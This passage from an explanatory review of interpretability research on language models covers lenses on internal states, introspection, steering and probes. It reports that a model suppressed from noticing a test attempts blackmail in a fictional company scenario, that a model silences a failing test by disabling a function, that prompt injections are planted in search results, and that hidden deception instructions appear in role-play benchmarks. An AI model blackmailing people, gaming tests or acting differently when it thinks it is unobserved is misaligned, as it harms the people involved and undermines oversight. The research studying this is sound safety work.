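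Nanda's team found that on two-step questions, swapping in the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate result, so the objection about "ant" and "6" remains unresolved for Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. He thinks the tests may have failed because his team made mistakes or because the model was weaker, and he is still convinced that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory. But the strongest evidence for silent reasoning through the J-space comes from studies of Claude models by the company that makes them.

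### Silent suspicions and the words they lead to

The lens can also show a judgement that a model never writes down. An auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team, and the model ignored them without comment. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the false results, which suggests that the model had classified them as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text.

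The researchers tested whether such silent judgements affect behaviour by returning to the fictional company in which an AI system can blackmail an executive. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from its internal state. After that, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

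Removing the representations clearly changes the outcome, but Nanda points out that the effect may come through the text. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may reason differently from then on. The crossed experiment described earlier could separate this effect from any direct effect of the representations.

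### Tasks that do not depend on the J-space

A model can use information without having it in the J-space. The clearest evidence comes from several tasks that depend on the same fact. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its state. When asked for the language, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

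"Spanish" appeared in the lens in all of these tasks, but the model depended on it only in some. This is another case where a method can read information from the model's state even though the model doesn't use it for the task.

In other cases, the information isn't in the J-space until the model needs to talk about it. To continue a text with lines of even length, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. They then replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties:

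| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue the text with suitable line breaks** | Line breaks at about the right place | No change |
| **State the length of the line** | 46 | 65 |
| **Give the first letter of that number** | F | S |

The model must have some internal measure of length in all three tasks, because its line breaks are correct. It seems to copy this measure into a form close to words only when a task requires it. Asking a model about a process can therefore create a representation that the process doesn't use.

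In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, find answers in a given text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But with the strongest version of this removal, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, and it became much worse at writing sonnets and translating.

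The treatment did much less harm on GSM8K when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think this is because the model no longer has to hold intermediate results internally once it has written them down. This fits the earlier account of writing as extra depth, but their method may exaggerate the difference. To avoid preventing the model from producing text, they left alone the directions for its ten most likely next tokens. The direction for 21 is therefore protected when the model is about to write 21, but it can be removed when the model calculates 21 silently on the way to another number.

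### From words to state

Instructions can put a concept into the J-space while the model writes about something else. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, although the model copied the sentence correctly. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

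When no instruction named the concept or sum, the target almost never appeared in the lens. But mentioning it somewhere in the prompt worked almost as well as telling the model to concentrate on it, so most of the effect may come from the word itself rather than the command. Telling models that the concept is irrelevant to the task gives better evidence that they can follow such commands. The target then appeared much less often than when the prompt only mentioned it, though still more often than when the prompt didn't contain it.

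Telling a model "do not think about" something was much less effective, and left the target at about the same level as merely mentioning it. The researchers compare this to the white bear effect, in which people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. A further test with 40 concepts compared the finished model with its base version, from before Anthropic trained it as an assistant. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial in both. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of the finished model's trials and 17% of the base version's, and the word "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

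The researchers suggest only tentatively that the finished model detects its failure to suppress the concept, because the words might be a reaction to the prohibition itself. Checking whether the words disappear when the model succeeds could distinguish these explanations, but it almost never succeeded in this test. The finished model's J-space also contains signs of objection when researchers force it to choose an option it had rejected.

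Questions, like instructions, can change how a model represents the same text. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to predict the word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Training can have a similar effect. Teaching a model to voice ethical principles when asked to reflect also brings those principles into its J-space when it isn't asked.

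However, an instruction can change what the model is ready to say about a text while leaving most of its representation of that text unchanged. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. They also used a probe that distinguishes real Python from other code, after removing the probe's J-space part. Across this and three similar tasks, the instruction moved the readings of such probes by at most about one standard deviation, while a real example moved them by three to six.

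### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens to write. In the company scenario, "blackmail" appeared only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a version that has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words. This version finds "blackmail", but it sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the intermediate steps.

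A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct thought or a confused one, and the lens can't show which concept has which role. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows almost nothing useful, and they don't know whether those layers contain nothing that words could express or the lens can't read it.

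The researchers also can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. They call the tasks that don't "automatic", but this is partly circular because they define automatic tasks partly as those that work without the J-space. They recommend the lens as one of several safety tools. A harmful behaviour that training has made routine might not pass through the J-space.

### Turning a state into text and back

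A method from May 2026 produces whole sentences instead of lists of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model. One receives a single internal state and describes it in text. The other receives only this text and tries to rebuild the state. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so it minimises

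$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\,\right],$$

where $h$ is the state, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the state that the second copy rebuilds from it.

At first, the describing copy produced nonsense. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each state. They measured success by the share of variance explained,

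$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2\,\right]},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. After the initial training the score was about 0.3 to 0.4, and after the full training 0.6 to 0.8.

These scores are high for a few paragraphs of text, but they don't guarantee that the description includes what matters for the answer. The J-space part of a concept contained only 6 to 7% of the variance but had most of the influence on the model's output, so a description could explain 70% of a state's variance and leave out such a part. The method also rewards descriptions for how well the state can be reconstructed from them, whether or not they are true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many details were invented. For example, when a text referred to a historical dynasty, the description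 might name a king who wasn't in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, especially if they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

Their best evidence that the descriptions have some connection to the model's behaviour comes from editing them. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its internal state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed every reference to the rabbit rhyme into one about a mouse, rebuilt the internal states from the original and edited descriptions, and used the difference between them as a steering vector. When they applied the vector strongly enough, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

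The descriptions have been more useful as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its internal state suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers.

Later tests show that the openly available versions do not reliably recover silent reasoning. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B had to answer competition problems immediately, without writing any steps, and each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. In one good case, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the description contained the formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2. But most descriptions contained no coherent chain of steps, and many listed several possible answers without identifying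 the one the model gave. Even when a description includes the steps, the describing copy could have worked out the problem and the answer from the state and invented the steps in between.

A successful edit can be misleading. One problem asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. Gemma answered 561 instead of 6, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. Editing the description to be about powers of two, and steering with the difference, produced the correct answer. But across 65 problems, vectors from a problem's own edited description corrected 11 answers, and vectors from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10, so almost any disturbance seems to have been enough.

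These open versions are weaker than Anthropic's. For the smallest, made for Qwen2.5 7B, most reconstructions on these problems were worse than a constant guess. The tests also used a single layer, about two thirds of the way up, where the model may not have reached its answer. The method could still work, but its descriptions are not yet reliable enough to treat as transcripts of the model's reasoning.

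### Asking the model about its own state

An investigator can also ask a model what is in its state, but a plausible answer may come from the conversation or from knowledge of how people describe their thoughts. To address this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added the vector for a known concept to the model's state, then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. He counted a success only if the model reported a thought before naming the concept, because a model that named the concept first might have noticed the strange word in its own text and inferred that a thought had been injected.

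Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It almost never reported a thought when there wasn't one. So the model can sometimes, but not usually, report its state without reading the answer from its own words.

Lindsey also put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's turn and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it called the word an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the model's earlier states, it more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model apparently checks its earlier states as well as the text when it judges whether it meant to write something. The invented reasons show that an answer can depend on the internal state and still describe it falsely.

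Gurnee and colleagues repeated the injection test with J-lens vectors. When they added the vector for "lightning" to Sonnet 4.5's states at the user's question, the model named lightning at the right point in its answer and not before. It named the injected concept in most trials, a much higher rate than Lindsey found, but the task was easier because the researchers had already begun the answer with a claim to have detected a thought. The model only had to identify it. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that are best at copying J-space content between positions, the success rate fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it. The reports therefore depend on particular heads that carry this content forward.

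Models can also learn from feedback to report and change parts of their internal state. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of sentences, each labeled according to how active a chosen direction had been in the model's own state. After enough examples, the models could predict the label for a new sentence and shift their activity in the requested direction. They did better when the direction had a clear meaning and accounted for more of the variance. The researchers conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity, which fits the J-space results. However, a model might also predict many of the labels from the meaning of the sentences.

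### Does the model have a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace proposed in one theory of consciousness. In that theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly work separately and without awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of these processes for speech, planning and reasoning. They argue that the J-space has a similar function, since the same content is available for reports and many kinds of reasoning, while routine processing goes on without it. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

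Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, welcome the comparison with the J-space but raise several objections. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they note that content enters the human workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. The first draft of the study hadn't shown this for the J-space. Anthropic's team then gave Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names. In the early layers, the internal state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other, even when the two were blended equally.

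Dehaene and Naccache's second concern was capacity. People can hold about three or four items in mind, while about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but many of these vectors are near-synonyms. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any single layer. Mental arithmetic also competed with other content. The result of a sum appeared in 95% of trials when the model had only the sum to do, but in 72% when it also had to keep a concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these results point to a limited capacity but think it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

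For Dehaene and Naccache, the largest difference is that the brain keeps a thought active through signals that travel in loops, whereas a transformer passes information only upwards through its layers. They allow that successive layers may partly replace such loops, as may successive tokens, because the model reads what it has written. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that writing tokens and reading them again may be one of the ways the model uses its workspace. On that view, the written reasoning is part of how the workspace operates rather than a report from it, and only limited information passes from one step to the next. Dehaene and Naccache also mention that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. Those differences matter for whether the model could be conscious, but much less for whether its representations drive its words.

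Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, question whether the J-space is a single thing. They think the study gives strong evidence that some representations are available for both report and reasoning. The claim that these representations form one connected stream is stronger. In such a stream, the current contents would influence what enters next, and shared mechanisms would pass them on. A global workspace would also need specialised processes for the stream to connect, and the study doesn't identify any.

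Their main reason for doubt is how the researchers found the J-space. The lens selects directions that strongly influence future words, so one would expect those directions to have wide effects inside the model even if they had little else in common. The attention heads that copy J-space content are some evidence for a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages and could hide large differences between concepts. To settle this, researchers would need to learn what brings a representation into the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues say they don't yet know.

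## Following the loop over many steps

Most experiments so far change the state or the text at one point and measure one result, usually the final answer. Under the mutual hypothesis, a slight early leaning can grow or fade as the text gets longer. To find out which happens, an experimenter has to follow the effect through the text and compare a run where the loop operates with one where it can't.

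### Steer briefly, then stop

1. Let the model write without steering and save the text.
2. Steer it at the last few tokens of the prompt, stop, and let it write freely.
3. Steer it in the same way again, but force it to follow the saved text.
4. At regular intervals, make a copy of each run, force an answer in the copy and record the probabilities.
5. Repeat with about 100 texts, and with random vectors.

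In the forced run, the steered states stay in the cache but can't change any words. The comparison has four possible outcomes:

| Free run | Forced run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect lasts | Effect fades | The words carried it |
| Effect lasts | Effect lasts | The cached states are enough, though the words may add to it |
| Effect fades | Effect fades | The leaning died out without help from the words |
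| Effect fades | Effect lasts | The model's new words cancelled it |

The saved text may contain arguments for "no" that suppress a leaning towards "yes" that would have persisted in a neutral text. It therefore helps to also have the unsteered model continue from the steered text, with a fresh cache. If the effect appears there too, the text alone can produce it.

### A small model of the feedback

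This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $s$ be the leaning, positive for "yes" and negative for "no". At each step the model writes something that supports "yes" ($w = +1$) or "no" ($w = -1$), and the leaning becomes

$$s_{n+1} = a\,s_n + b\,w_n, \qquad \text{average of } w_n = \tanh(k s_n / 2).$$

Here $a$ is the share of the leaning that carries over to the next step without the effect of the written words, $b$ is how strongly a written step changes the leaning, and $k$ is how strongly the leaning determines what the model writes. The tanh appears because each step is "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-ks})$.

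For small $x$, $\tanh(x)$ is almost equal to $x$, so near zero each step multiplies the average leaning by $a + bk/2$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, this factor is 0.9 when $k = 2$, and the leaning fades. When $k = 3$ the factor is 1.1, and the leaning grows until the tanh flattens out, then settles near 0.53. The table shows a leaning that starts at 0.1, using the average of $w$ at every step.

| | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | In the long run |
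|---|---|---|---|
| **Free run, $k = 2$** | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0 |
| **Free run, $k = 3$** | 0.156 | 0.235 | 0.53 |
| **Forced run, difference from the unsteered run** | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0 |

In the forced run, the steered and unsteered models read the same words, so the difference between them halves at every step, whatever $k$ is. Growth requires the words and the leaning to influence each other. If the words don't move the leaning ($b = 0$) or the leaning doesn't affect the words ($k = 0$), the factor is 0.5. If the model tends to write objections to its own leaning, $k$ is negative. With $k = -2$ the factor is 0.1, and the leaning almost vanishes after a step or two.

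A real run produces one definite step at a time, and in this model a few contrary steps can reverse the leaning. The effect of the initial push therefore eventually disappears from the average over very many runs, even with $k = 3$, although at any moment most runs lean clearly one way or the other. An experimenter should look at individual runs as well as the average.

### What a brief push leaves behind

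No one seems to have published the full comparison, but two studies from autumn 2026 cover parts of it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested the free run. They steered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters at the last token of the prompt, or for five tokens starting there, then stopped steering. On tasks such as refusing harmful requests or writing politely, this often had much of the effect of steering at every token.

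In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, the user asked how to make a dangerous drug. Steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse. The word "Sorry" could explain the rest, since a refusal is its most natural continuation. Another result is harder to explain by the generated words. On mathematics problems, brief steering changed whether the model put its final answer in a box or in plain text, although all the reasoning came between the steering and the answer. Unless the reasoning mentioned the format, the cache probably carried the formatting instruction. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a lasting internal state from an effect that passes through the generated words.

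Some evidence suggests there is no lasting state within a single pass. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), researchers added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers between had computed from it. In all 14 cases, the effect on the task disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, from about layer 18 to 25. The models did not quickly turn the vector into a representation that lasted after the vector was removed. However, the effects of brief steering can still reach later tokens through the cache.

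In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) measured how much such cached effects matter when the words are fixed. He steered Qwen3-1.7B at every paragraph break with a vector that discourages rechecking. He then ran 789 of the resulting answers through the model again, once with the steering and once without, and compared each token's probability.

About 1% of the tokens came directly after a steered break, where steering typically changed the probability by a factor of 793. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the factors were between 0.8 and 1.2. Only 30 of 1.9 million tokens had a factor above 10.

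This suggests that steering affects the later text mainly by changing a few words at the breaks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many tokens in any text are almost certain and would have a ratio near 1 anyway. Small changes can also compound, and a 1% change at each of 500 tokens, all in the same direction, multiplies to a factor of 145. Vitenko also forced in the steered text, not the unsteered text. His test therefore shows how little the steered states add to the effect of the words they helped produce, but not whether they could have sustained an effect when the text favored a different continuation.

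### Errors that lead to more errors

The words a model writes can carry a mistake into later steps, as well as a leaning. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described "snowballing" hallucinations, in which a model that has given a wrong answer goes on to make further false claims to support it.

A long task can fail without any such feedback. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 regardless of what came before, its chance of making no errors falls below half after 69 steps. With feedback, the error rate itself rises once the text contains errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for this by having models keep a running total. In every turn the user named a word, and the model looked up the word's number in a list in the prompt and added it to the total. The models answered without written reasoning.

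Nearly all the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but by turn 15, the best Qwen3 or Gemma 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Old mistakes therefore didn't count twice, but accuracy still fell from turn to turn.

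To test how much of that decline came from earlier errors rather than the growing length of the text, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. With a correct history, the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell steadily as the share of errors rose. Since the length stayed the same, the content of the earlier answers must have caused the drop. Larger models handled length better but were no less affected by errors.

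Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. But the setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing earlier turns helped the other models too. So reasoning may help here by keeping earlier mistakes from affecting later answers, rather than by correcting them.

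Errors also build up more easily when each step is harder. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter, which only goes up by one, stays correct under conditions where the running total goes wrong. Updating the total takes a lookup and a sum of two-digit numbers at every turn, so earlier errors are more likely to cause new ones.

These experiments show that words influence later words. They don't identify the internal state that passes the influence on, which could be a general expectation of mistakes or something else. A written error also doesn't always cause more errors. GPT-OSS-20B explicitly corrected most of the wrong digits that Kang and colleagues planted in its sums.

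### Recovering while the steering continues

Models occasionally correct themselves even while still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 "explain how" questions and steered the models at every token towards an unrelated concept. For each concept, they chose a steering strength that made the first attempt poor but usually still readable. They then used another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, to find explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and to score each attempt from 0 to 100.

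In one run, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The new attempt scored 75, up from 0, though it included a stray reference to refraction.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered responses and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in under 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. Models therefore do recover from steering, but rarely. The count misses any responses that drifted back to the topic without an explicit restart.

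The restart could come from the model's internal state or from reading its own off-topic text. To find out whether the text was enough, McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue from the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% when steering was on for the same questions. About 95% of its restarts led to improvement, while only about half did under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger the correction, and steering made it rarer and less successful.

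Once a model has returned to the topic, its own on-topic words could keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues checked this on 447 recoveries by scoring what the model wrote under continued steering, on a different scale from before:

| Text written under steering | Score |
|---|---|
| **From the start, with nothing before it** | 8.7 |
| **After an on-topic passage from an unsteered run** | 30.4 |
| **The model's own text after its correction** | 54.5 |

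The on-topic passage was as long as the model's own corrected text but gave only about half the improvement. An explicit correction may be a stronger cue than an ordinary passage, or the model's act of correcting itself may activate something inside it that resists the steering. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the researchers chose the model's own texts from runs in which it recovered, while the other continuations included failures.

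The model's internal state probably still contributes to restarts and recoveries. Twenty-six features of that state differed between on-topic and off-topic responses. Switching them off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features that were equally active caused no reduction. But about half of the 26 were more active in on-topic text, so they don't form a simple detector of digressions.

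An instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of responses and recovered in 14.8%. The proportion of restarts that succeeded hardly changed. In terms of the small model above, the instruction made contrary steps more common without making each one more effective.

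### Context and steering on one scale

If text can hold out against steering, one can ask how much text it takes to offset a given push. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose measuring both in log-odds. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make certain statements, for example ones typical of a narcissist. Before the question, they placed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had already answered as such a person would. They also steered the model towards or away from the personality with strength $m$. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer in character, after $N$ exchanges, is

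$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The letters $a$ and $b$ have new meanings here. $b$ is the model's initial log-odds, usually negative for an unpleasant personality, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. The last term is the evidence from the text, which grows more slowly than the number of exchanges because each new exchange adds less than the one before. The effects of steering and text on the log-odds are added together.

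The text and the steering together outweigh the initial reluctance when the log-odds reach zero, at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With the invented values $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an unsteered model needs $4^2 = 16$ exchanges to reach the crossing point. Steering of strength 1 lowers this to $2^2 = 4$, and steering of strength −1 raises it to $6^2 = 36$. Both shift the log-odds by 2 units, but the first removes 12 exchanges while the second adds 20. Near the crossing point, a small change in either the text or the steering can change the behaviour sharply.

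For steering strengths not used in the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour over five personalities. The predicted and observed crossing points correlated at 0.97. Similar results held for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few exchanges. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and the answers approached 50% even after many exchanges, presumably because the steering had damaged the model. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

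The researchers wrote the exchanges, so the model's leaning couldn't influence them, and the experiment contains no loop. In free writing, an early push could shift the log-odds directly and also make the model write sentences that then count as evidence. Unlike in the small model above, old evidence doesn't fade in the formula, so a model that has written many sentences in one direction would need many more in the other to return.

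### Conversations that reverse a probe

The common scale works only if the steering direction keeps its meaning while the text grows. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that it sometimes doesn't. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions followed by either answer, and trained a probe on its state at the "Yes" or "No" to tell factual answers from false ones. They then measured

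$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A negative margin means that the probe rates the false answers as more factual.

An initial probe, trained without any preceding conversation, failed an easy test. The margin turned negative after the prompt announced an "opposite day" and gave two reversed answers as examples. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the factual one. The researchers therefore trained a more robust probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

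This probe also reversed over longer conversations, but only for the subject under discussion. In one conversation, the model came to claim that it was conscious. In another, it taught the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. By the end of each, the margin for questions about that subject was negative, while the margin for basic science stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed as well:

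| Share of factual answers | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General facts** | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| **The model's identity** | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| **The model's consciousness** | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| **Chakras** | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers took both conversations from elsewhere and replayed them as if Gemma had written its side, so reading the words was enough to reverse the representation. The result was similar when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

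The subject matter alone doesn't explain the change. The margin moved much less after a science fiction story about a language model that becomes conscious than after the conversation. In a scripted argument between two models, it swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. It partly recovered after a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier statements about chakras. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representation follows the role the model is playing, and that the model's underlying knowledge may not have changed. The rapid swings support this, since a lasting change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every speaker.

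These results suggest that a fixed probe trained on short prompts could label a false claim as factual late in a conversation. Testing the probe on general knowledge at that point wouldn't reveal the problem, because it still labels those answers correctly. The test has to use questions about the subject of the conversation and be repeated at several points in it. Training a new probe on the late states could also show whether the model still distinguishes true from false answers along a different direction. In the free and forced runs described above, a change in what the probe measures could likewise be mistaken for a change in the model's leaning.

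The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers found that steering along one direction, at the token before the answer, made Gemma more likely to say "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. The same steering made it more likely to say "no" after the chakra conversation, but still "yes" after the consciousness conversation. This would mean that the sign of $a$ had changed in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which treats $a$ as a constant. They may not have seen this because their contexts consisted of many similar exchanges.

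Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one, so it may be stronger in larger models. Because the probe reads the model's state after the answer is in the text, it can't show whether the reversed representation caused Gemma's false answers.

### An objection that doesn't reach the text

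In the chakra conversation, the state and the text moved together, but they can also stay in conflict. In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of goals with no generally accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When the model clearly preferred one goal, they forced its response to begin with the other and let it continue.

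Immediately after the forced choice, the J-lens showed the word "BUT". The word appeared much more weakly when the forced choice was the one the model preferred, and in the base version of the model. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. In 11% it ended its response, and in the one remaining case it took back the choice and said it had no preferences.

The researchers compared this with two kinds of forced error: a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, and a choice that clearly contradicted another person's aims. The model argued for the forced text in only 3% of these cases, and nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

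So a model doesn't always continue in line with words it was forced to write. Conflict words such as "false" and "despite" appeared in the J-lens for the errors too, but in those cases the model went on to write an open objection. An internal sign of disagreement is therefore a poor guide to whether the text will reject the forced words. The difference may arise because a wrong capital contradicts a fact, while a model can argue either side of a question of values without writing anything false.

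The experiment doesn't show whether "BUT" influences what the model writes. Strengthening it might make the model reverse its choice, and removing it might make the model stop less often. Applying the J-lens to each sentence of the argument would also be useful. If "BUT" fades as the case for the rejected option grows, the model's own text is gradually overriding its objection.

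## Training one side and observing the other

Every experiment so far has changed a state or a text while leaving the model's weights fixed, so the change lasted only for that run. Training changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The state $h_t = F_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ becomes $F_{\theta'}(x_1, \dots, x_t)$, so the same text produces a different state in every later run.

Training a model to predict a paragraph can also change how it represents the page before it. Within a run, a word can't affect the states at earlier positions. In training, the software measures how badly the model predicted the target words, calculates how much each state contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Earlier states contribute because the model uses them, through attention, to predict later words.

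If training a model to write a certain kind of text also changes its internal states when it isn't writing that kind of text, then the writing and the states depend on shared weights. It doesn't follow that the words cause the states within any single run.

### The procedure and its controls

1. Save the model's states and answers on a fixed set of prompts.
2. Train one side only. To train the text, compute the error on the chosen words alone. To train the state, add a vector during training or give the states a target of their own.
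3. Train a second copy for equally long on text of the same length and style that lacks the content in question.
4. Test both copies in contexts unlike the training ones, without asking for the trained text.
5. Remove the changed representation from both copies and from the original model, then test again.

Without the second copy, any change might come from extra training in general. Testing the model in new contexts shows whether it learned more than a response to familiar prompts. Removing the representation from the trained model shows whether the new behaviour depends on it, and removing it from the original model shows how much harm the removal does by itself.

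### Training a reflection that the model never writes

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an experiment of this kind. If a model reasons silently with representations of words it could write, then changing what it would write when asked to reflect should change how it reasons when nobody asks. The researchers call their method counterfactual reflection training and applied it to Claude Haiku 4.5:

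1. They took 10,000 task prompts from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, let the model start on each task, and cut the transcript off at a random turn. In some transcripts the model had already done something undesirable, such as disabling a function to silence a failing test.
2. They added a short question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
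4. They deleted the principles and trained the model on the reflection alone, not on anything it had done in the task.

At test time, nobody asked the model for a reflection and it didn't write one. The first benchmark had 27 long transcripts in which an agent failed to find a software bug and created another by editing the code. The model had to summarise the agent's progress. The second had 100 short role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive. In one, a medical consultant must promote traditional remedies over evidence-based medicine. Another language model graded the responses from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for open deception.

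After training, the J-lens showed more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" before the model responded. The researchers removed the vectors for 176 such tokens on the first benchmark and 63 on the second.

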